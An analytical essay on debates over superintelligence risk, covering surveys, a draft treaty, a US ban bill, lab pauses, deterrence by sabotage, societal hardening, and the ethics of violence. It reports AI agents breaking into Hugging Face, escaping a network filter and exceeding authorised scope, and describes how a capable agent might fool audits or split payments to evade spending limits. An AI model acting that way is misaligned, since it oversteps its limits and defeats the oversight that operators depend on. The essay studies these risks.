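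The comparison of AI to libraries, markets and bureaucracies fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent. A library doesn't make plans or carry them out, whereas developers now train models to finish long tasks and give them the software to do so. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models of this kind. The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because markets and bureaucracies often produce results that nobody wanted. In a bank run, for example, each depositor acts sensibly and the bank collapses. People who fear gradual disempowerment worry about something similar. The cultural account is most useful for asking who owns the models and whose knowledge they use, questions the camp tends to neglect.

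### The charge of distraction

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, objects to how superintelligence is debated. Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that writers first suppose superintelligence may come and then treat its arrival as given. In their view, this leads writers to ask how to align it, when citizens should first be asking what kinds of AI they want and who should be allowed to build them.

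This is a fair criticism of executives who announce that superintelligence is coming and that they must build it first. It does not fit the people in the camp who campaign for a ban, because they would not seek one if they thought superintelligence was inevitable.

Müller and Spielkamp also object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. On this view, even a 1% chance of a disaster that would prevent trillions of future lives outweighs any injustice happening now. Müller and Spielkamp add that human rights abuses might lead to catastrophe by weakening democracies until they can't cooperate against a serious threat. Their objection to the arithmetic is strong, but the camp's case doesn't depend on longtermism, because anyone who accepts an estimate like Evan Hubinger's has reason enough to act for the sake of people already alive.

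The charge that the camp draws attention from present harms is partly about money. Müller and Spielkamp think companies like to talk about extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits. In their view, either AI stays controllable and business continues, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. This argument was more plausible before OpenAI shelved a model it couldn't keep within its authorised scope. Their examples of large safety grants don't establish whether fear of extinction takes money from work on discrimination or labour conditions, because they don't show where the money would otherwise have gone. AlgorithmWatch says it also takes long-term risks seriously, so its disagreement with the camp is mostly about priorities.

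### What Field's survey found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for these outlooks among people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated how well they knew four machine-learning concepts and four safety concepts, and rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the results for five of the statements.

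| Statement | Agree, all groups | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
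| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements belong to the opposite cluster, "AI as an uncontrollable agent". These clusters are tendencies, and they overlap. Since 77% agreed with the last statement and 43% with the second, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Safety researchers were much closer to everyone else on whether AI will try to preserve itself than on whether we could turn it off anyway.

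The finding most useful to the camp is that the better respondents knew instrumental convergence, the less likely they were to call the risks overstated. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew it, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But fewer than 30 people knew it, so that 15% is about four people.

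Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The survey can't show this, because people who are already worried have a reason to read about AI safety, while those who find the first argument silly have little reason to continue. The safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey, also knew less about machine-learning methods, so a sceptic could as easily blame their fear on ignorance.

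Field also tested more directly whether reading about AI risk changes people's opinions. Respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that never mentioned AGI or extinction. None of the passages clearly changed people's opinions. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, and only 87 people continued past it to the last part of the survey, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

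### The points of disagreement

| Question | Tool view | The camp |
|---|---|---|
| What is advanced AI? | A general-purpose technology, with as much power as people give it | An agent that may pursue goals nobody chose |
| How fast will it change society? | Over decades, as organisations adapt | Possibly within a few years, once AI does AI research |
| Can we switch it off? | Yes, if we limit its access and keep people in charge | Perhaps not, once it has the ability and a reason to stop us |
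| Who causes the harm? | Mostly companies, governments and criminals | The AI itself, though people may cause harm too |
| What should we do first? | Build resilience and gather evidence on how people use AI | Prevent anyone from losing control of superintelligence, though members disagree about how |

People who see AI as a tool do not necessarily expect it to turn out well. Narayanan and Kapoor list mass surveillance, rising inequality, the decline of the free press and support for authoritarian rule among the likely dangers, and they compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, with its harsh working conditions and exploitation. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it needs separate treatment. One of Field's respondents took a very pessimistic version of the tool view, in which the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Optimists who look forward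 to a benevolent superintelligence are closer than these pessimists to the camp's view of what AI will become, but they disagree more with the camp about what to do.

People can also hold views from both columns. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will change employment slowly, but he does not agree that it is a normal risk. Thompson (2026) writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". The 2025 guide says that somebody could believe its economic argument and doubt its safety argument, because the two have little in common.

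### Where the two sides agree

In July 2025, some of the people who wrote *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* attended a workshop to look for strong disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, two of his *AI 2027* co-authors, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini.

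Much of their agreement depends on "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, including learning and adapting, but faster and cheaper. They all expect AI to behave as a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and they agree that things will not be normal at all if somebody builds and deploys it within a decade. They all expected AI to beat experts on most existing tests soon, and none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029. So neither high test scores nor embarrassing mistakes show which side is right.

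The joint statement also says that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to keep working, but *AI 2027* predicts that those controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

Recursive self-improvement is the development most likely to settle the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it would lead to superintelligence, but they acknowledge in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless a discontinuity occurs, and explained why he wasn't very worried about self-improvement.

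The following month, Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. METR's November study of Anthropic also suggests that agents can't yet do such research, but the essay offers only early evidence from two case studies, which isn't enough to predict how soon agents might be able to.

### A company run by AI agents

Suppose a wholesaler of machine parts wants to hand its purchasing, pricing, payments and customer service to AI agents. On the tool view, the firm should start with a small task, such as refunds under $50, and add more as the agents prove reliable. The agent that orders stock should not be able to pay suppliers, and payments should stop automatically at a daily limit. If the agents keep ordering the wrong parts, the firm will lose customers and will either fix the agents or stop using them.

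Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage this sort of care, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that market forces didn't have this effect on social media, because harm is much harder to trace to a feed than to a car.

The camp expects competition to push the wholesaler to drop human checks, because a rival that drops them will have lower costs until something goes wrong. After a few years, nobody at the firm may remember how to do the purchasing, so switching off the agents would mean closing the business.

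Audits would help less with a deceptive agent than with a careless one. Suppose the agents make 20,000 decisions a day and staff check 200 at random. If one decision in 100 is faulty, staff will find about two faults a day and soon notice the pattern. If an agent does one very harmful thing in a year, staff have only a 1% chance of checking that decision. The daily payment limit is a better protection because it works even when nobody is checking. A capable agent might still get round it by spreading the money over many days or by persuading an employee to raise the limit.

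Both sides would advise firms against giving AI full control today. The joint statement opposes giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, and names technology companies among its examples. The two sides differ over how much damage a firm could do by ignoring this advice. A wholesaler whose agents misbehave would probably just go bankrupt. The camp worries more about an AI laboratory handing over control, or about thousands of firms relying on copies of one model that could all fail together. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear a single system running too much, and they propose having many competing systems. That would protect customers from one developer's mistake, but not from a fault that every developer's training methods produce.

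## What defending against superintelligence would involve

The camp wants protection from a system capable enough to get round controls such as the spending limits a company sets for its AI agents. People have proposed four main defences: not building superintelligence, building it more slowly, threatening to sabotage any country that tries to build it first, and hardening society so that attacks do less damage. Someone can support several at once, but the defences rest on different assumptions about how much warning people will get and whether governments will cooperate.

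### A treaty enforced through chips

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

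The treaty would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. It works through hardware because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
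| Above 10^24 | Prohibited | More than two years |

The times assume that each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. The largest cluster anyone could legally keep outside a monitored facility would be equivalent to 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster that size would take about two years to reach the upper limit.

That limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. People could keep using existing models and developing specialised products such as self-driving cars, but they would give up whatever benefits more capable general models might have brought.

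Counting chips is not enough, because better algorithms cut the operations needed to train an equally capable model by about two thirds each year. After four years, a developer could match a model at the upper limit with 1/81 of the operations, and the 16 chips could do the work in nine days. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

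The plan is weakest at controlling algorithmic progress. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily detect an idea sent by email. Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of efficiency gains at once. If Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm might run on a gaming graphics card, counting data-centre chips would not reveal it. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if such a method succeeded.

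### Finding the chips

Inspectors would also have to know where the existing chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because secret data centres seem hard to detect. It warns that very capable AI might defeat verification methods, which is a reason to set them up early.

American experience with export controls shows how hard tracking could be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. If inspectors lost track of one chip in a thousand in a stock that size, 880 would be missing, 55 times as many as the treaty would allow in an unmonitored cluster. Chinese developers had also been renting restricted chips in data centres abroad, and the department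 did not address this loophole until 16 November.

Some of the technology for tracking chips may arrive even without the treaty. Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud companies will have to verify the location of its chips, and leaders of both parties in the House want chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. Those restrictions are meant to keep the US ahead of China, whereas the treaty needs China's help, but location verification would be useful for either purpose.

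### China and the power of governments

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, and suggest starting with less demanding steps that build trust.

The two governments have since taken one such step. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. They planned another exchange by November. The channel might stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either side can train.

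Countries could also cheat or refuse to join, and a treaty that every country must obey can't rely on persuasion alone. Its members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt a forbidden project themselves. Scher and colleagues are vague about what the disruption would involve.

Another objection is that the treaty would give governments too much power, since officials would control the largest computers and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues agree that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but reply that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling the first aligned superintelligence. That is a good answer to critics who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming have no reason to accept the surveillance.

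ControlAI wants a similar prohibition. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

### The ban bill in Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest thing in American politics to MIRI's plan. Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Greg Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office.

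The sponsors have had trouble defining what they want to ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before introducing the bill, includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a lawyer might argue that some existing models qualify. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports a higher bar in the bill itself, which covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

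The accompanying pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's upper limit. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This might stop a company from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

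According to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* in Tom's Guide, the department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or make them inoperable. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

Both bills are still in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. The Democrats won both chambers in November, so the sponsors can reintroduce them with better prospects. But the party will have only 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat supported a ban, which is far from certain, it would need substantial Republican support to become law under Trump.

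### Slowing down

Sanders has little patience with a gentler approach, saying in September that when you are racing towards a cliff, "You hit the brakes." Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued for easing off in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, the essay set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

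Evaluators could tell outsiders whether a company was keeping its promises, but they don't slow AI development by themselves. METR's November study of Anthropic shows how useful access to a company can be, because it measured a speed-up over a period that included the chief executive's call for a slower pace.

Coordination is harder, because each company wants the others to act first. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, collects examples from early 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions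 to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Companies' agreeing to slow down together may also be illegal. The law firm briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A legal limit on everyone would avoid that problem, so companies that sincerely want a slower pace have a reason to ask for legislation.

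### The laboratories' own pauses

The companies have shown they can stop work when they choose. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another of its agents got past a network filter, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

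These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But the companies paused to repair faults after accidents, and they decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart. A laboratory without an accident would not have had that reason to pause.

Paul Christiano wants developers to slow down now and to build the means to slow down more sharply later. There is a good case for doing both. A year's delay is probably more useful when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study systems similar to the one they are worried about. But the means of slowing down must be ready by then, and a system for tracking the world's chips could take years to build.

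Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an emergency brake on AI computing in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies renewed their authorisation every week. In an emergency, withholding authorisation could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

Scher and colleagues object to any plan that postpones the real pause, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained such a model, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. They also doubt that a short pause would be enough even if AI could do alignment research, because an early system might be unable to solve the problem or might itself be misaligned. The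 difficulty of predicting danger is a strong reason not to rely solely on a later pause, but Christiano's plan doesn't rely solely on one.

A pause in training also loses some of its value if companies keep building data centres. A developer that quadruples its computing power each year would end a one-year pause with four times as much, and could quickly make up some of the lost time. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop new construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Sanders and Steve Bannon both oppose data centres, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Even if the act passed, developers could build abroad unless there were an international agreement.

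### What the White House has agreed to

The Trump administration prefers to let companies police themselves. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring describe its four layers:

- **Internal controls:** the company monitors its models during training and use, and keeps them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
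- **An internal team:** staff check that the controls work and fix any problems.
- **An external auditor:** an independent organisation checks the controls too.
- **A board committee:** independent directors receive reports from the team and the auditor.

The ban on unintended hacking addresses what went wrong in July, and an outside auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was running its tests without its best monitoring. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Each company is responsible for fixing whatever its auditor finds. None of the four layers requires anyone to slow down, and the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the layers into law.

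On the same day, Trump signed an executive order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). For now, the government will apply the existing legal definition of AI to the new term, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. "Super Intelligence" in American official documents can therefore mean an ordinary chatbot, and its use is not evidence that an official expects machines to surpass people. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

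The task force that followed the change of name might be relevant to defence, though the change itself has little to do with it. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the beginning of February. Trump has told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", so it is unlikely to recommend slowing down. Executive Order 14409 had already ruled out compulsory licensing of new models.

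Lau and colleagues report that the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the safety of advanced models, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than it. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, partly to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Audits of self-improvement would fall far short of a ban, but they would give the government an early view of the process the camp fears most.

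### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta, doubt that voluntary restraint will work. They argue that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would stop, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

They propose relying on fear of sabotage instead. A state that sees a rival trying to build superintelligence is in danger whatever happens. If the rival keeps control, it may dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is at risk. The threatened state therefore has good reason to wreck the project, and a rival that knows this has good reason not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They set out a ladder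 of increasingly serious actions:

1. **Espionage:** spies read developers' messages and find out what they are training.
2. **Covert sabotage:** hackers or insiders quietly corrupt the training or make chips fail, so that the model disappoints its makers.
3. **Open cyberattack:** the state disrupts a data centre, its cooling or its power supply.
4. **Physical attack:** the state strikes the data centre or a power plant. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary.
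5. **Wider hostilities:** the state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They believe this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and saboteurs could still reach it through its staff or software. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to make their threats clear, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that rivals do not attack data centres that only serve customers. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

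In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi thinks the plan may be worth having in reserve but doubts that it describes the current situation. Deterrence works only if each government believes that its rival takes superintelligence seriously and would attack in time, and that the attack would succeed or lead to total war. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of noticing the project in time, the same chance of then deciding to attack, and the same chance of succeeding. The project then has about a 49% chance of surviving, and a government that hoped to dominate the world might accept those odds. Zvi points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons because it gambled, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it.

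Detection may be the hardest step. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what is running inside it. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a foreign intelligence service would know less than the company. The service would also have to judge when an attack was justified, because acting too early might hit a harmless product, while waiting too long would mean facing a superintelligence.

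Zvi suggests that even successful sabotage could delay a project by only a few months, since developers keep backups, and that sabotage will become harder as AI does more of the checking. A few months could still be valuable if both governments used them to negotiate, but otherwise the saboteur would have to keep attacking.

The attacks might also escalate. Zvi thinks that firing missiles at many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war. Victims of cyberattacks may also blame the wrong culprit. Hugging Face did not know at first who had broken into its servers. If American AI agents escaped into a Chinese laboratory's network, Beijing could easily mistake the intrusion for the covert sabotage on Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder, and retaliate. The new US–China incident channel would be most useful in such a case.

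MAIM is more convincing as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. MIRI's proposed treaty also relies on disruption as a last resort, but its inspectors would first try to establish what a suspected country was doing. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have made the explicit threats that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. One of those colleagues, Wang, now runs a laboratory that a rival might attack if it followed their advice.

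### Hardening society

The last defence is to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, which needs no agreement with rivals. Buterin called for this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, under the name "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. His examples include cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. He likes this approach partly because it doesn't require trusting a single government or company with control over AI. People who see AI as a tool favour resilience for similar reasons.

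Much of the work is routine. AI can find software flaws for developers to fix, but a fix protects only those who install it. If 10,000 organisations use a faulty program and 99% update it within a month, an attacker still has 100 targets. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse orders for the DNA of known pathogens, and Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to screen users' requests similarly. They think attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure, so they would combine better defences with limits on who can use the most dangerous models.

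Scher and colleagues support this work but think it is not enough. Some weapons may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage at first, since an AI could attack a power grid before its operators had secured it. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack that nobody has prepared for.

Hardening is more useful against weaker systems that have begun to misbehave. Ordinary care with login credentials, for example, would have closed one of the openings that OpenAI's agents used at Hugging Face. Better defences could also deter an AI from trying to take over, by keeping its chance of success too low for rebelling to be worth the risk.

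Against a true superintelligence, the benefit is much less certain. It could look for any route people had left open, and it might not need to break into anything if they willingly gave it money and authority. Buterin answers that defenders will have powerful AI too. In his 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, he complained that the leading AI gains extraordinary powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He is right that a fair comparison has to include the defenders' AI. But that AI would have to be nearly as capable as the attacker's and be on the defenders' side, so his answer depends on progress on alignment.

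The best place to start hardening may be the laboratories. If thieves can copy a model, they can keep using it even if its developer pauses. Better security would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to computers outside the company. But it would also hinder the foreign spies whom MAIM relies on to discover a dangerous project in time to stop it. A government that wanted both secure laboratories and stable deterrence would have to let inspectors in.

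## How much the risk justifies, and whether it justifies violence

The defences the camp proposes have serious drawbacks. A long halt would postpone whatever good advanced AI could do, and sabotage could start a war. Members of the camp think even a modest probability of extinction justifies large sacrifices, because they judge a risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. But some of them would board if it were the only way to reach a hospital, so the benefits of going ahead matter too.

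### A worked example

Invented round figures can illustrate the tradeoff in delaying superintelligence. Suppose governments could delay it by five years, and researchers used the time to cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80 million lives in expectation. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented a fifth of those deaths, the delay would result in 12 million more deaths a year, or 60 million in all. On these figures, the delay would save a net 20 million lives, but small changes to them can reverse the result.

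| Case | Expected lives saved by lower extinction risk | Lives lost by waiting | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 80 million | 60 million | +20 million |
| The delay cuts the risk only to 4.5% | 40 million | 60 million | −20 million |
| The delay cuts the risk to 2% | 240 million | 60 million | +180 million |
| AI would have prevented a third of deaths | 80 million | 100 million | −20 million |
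| AI would have prevented a twentieth of deaths | 80 million | 15 million | +65 million |
| The same cut in risk takes ten years | 80 million | 120 million | −40 million |
| The delay raises the risk to 5.5% | −40 million | 60 million | −100 million |
| We also count 100 billion future people | 1,080 million | 60 million | +1,020 million |

In the starting example, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.75 percentage points. The original level of risk makes no difference, since a cut from 50% to 49% saves as many expected lives as a cut from 2% to 1%. A high p(doom) is not enough to justify a delay, so someone who thinks AI will kill us whatever we do has less reason to want one than someone who puts the risk at 3% and thinks five years of research would halve it.

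The table also counts every death equally, though many of the people AI could save would be old, while extinction would kill children too. If each victim of extinction lost 40 years of life on average and each person saved by AI gained 10, the delay would save 3.2 billion years of life and lose 600 million. But if AI cured ageing, a person it saved could gain as many years as a victim of extinction would lose, and the comparison would again be 80 million lives saved against 60 million lost.

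Counting future generations has a much larger effect. If the calculation includes 100 billion future people, cutting the risk by about 0.06 percentage points is enough to justify the delay. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might live if humanity spread through space, and concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Some philosophers reject this because they don't think we wrong people by failing to bring them into existence. Including future people can also strengthen the case against waiting. If a delay raised the risk by half a percentage point, the expected loss would be 540 million lives with future people included, rather than 40 million.

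### Whether the estimates are good enough

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply usable figures for such a calculation. In a 2024 essay, they considered three ways to arrive at a probability. Insurers count past cases, but no superintelligence has existed yet. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory predicts what an AI will do. The third way is personal judgement, which is worth little unless the person has a record of being right about similar questions.

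Such a record is very hard to build for rare disasters. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each of them 5%, and none happens. That result had an 82% chance if the first forecaster was right and a 36% chance if the second was, so it favours the first by little more than two to one. These forecasters differ by four percentage points, while the 5% and 4% in the example above differ by only one.

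The camp can reply that a government has to decide even without a number, and that letting companies continue also relies on a guess about the risk, stated or not. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a reliable estimate as evidence that the risk is low. It doesn't show that a delay would do more good than harm, because that depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk, which the p(doom) figures in the press don't measure.

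Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against a halt lasting decades, which could lead to a great many deaths if the fear were mistaken. It is much weaker against outside audits of the laboratories, which would do far less harm. If audits cut the risk by even a thousandth of a percentage point, they would save 80,000 expected lives.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

But the same arithmetic could justify almost anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but he can always make the threat big enough to outweigh our doubts, so a person who simply multiplied probability by harm would have to pay him.

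Albert Wenger holds that any probability of extinction above zero is enough, but there is also some tiny chance that a delay would leave humanity without the AI it needed to stop a plague, and we can't tell which tiny chance is larger. Most of the camp can answer that they are not talking about tiny chances. Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10%, for example, is not far below the one-in-six chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette. Someone who defends a policy by multiplying its tiny effect on the risk by trillions of future lives can't give this answer.

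### The risks of waiting

A delay could also increase the danger. More reckless developers might catch up with the careful ones, or trying to enforce a halt might lead to war. Other threats would also continue in the meantime. If engineered plagues and nuclear war together carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would remove that risk, waiting five years adds about half a percentage point of risk. That cancels half the benefit in the starting example and turns a gain of 20 million lives into a loss of 20 million.

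Supporters of a delay reply that some medical progress would continue, since even MIRI's draft treaty allows existing models and new specialised ones. If those tools could prevent half the deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, waiting would lead to 30 million additional deaths instead of 60 million. People can also reverse a mistaken delay, unlike extinction, though governments that had gained control of the world's chips might be slow to give up that control.

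### Sarah Connor and Miles Dyson

In *Terminator 2*, Sarah Connor knows that Miles Dyson's chip will lead to a war that kills three billion people, and she decides to kill him to prevent it. She shoots at him through the window of his house and misses, then goes inside and wounds him. But she can't pull the trigger again with his young son trying to shield him. When Dyson learns what his chip will do, he protests that he is being judged for things he hasn't done yet, and then agrees to destroy his work.

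Sarah Connor's knowledge of the future gives her a better excuse than any real attacker could have. Suppose a man believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and a one-in-a-million chance that killing a particular researcher would prevent it. By his arithmetic, the murder would save 800 lives in expectation. But the murder might make extinction more likely, for example by driving AI research into secrecy or discrediting the people who want to regulate it. He can't show that this chance is smaller than one in a million, so he doesn't know whether the murder would increase or reduce the expected number of deaths.

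Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests how an attack might nonetheless seem like the lesser evil to a radicalised young man. He might think of the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. But unlike the person at the lever, he could not be sure what his action would do.

The target also has rights. Most people accept killing in self-defence only when someone poses an immediate threat and there is no less harmful way to stop them. Dyson is at home with his family and has no idea that his work is dangerous. Researchers at today's laboratories have heard the warnings, so they can't plead ignorance, but they aren't trying to kill anybody. Their opponents can vote, protest, sue and lobby instead. Even in the film, telling Dyson the truth was a less harmful way to stop him.

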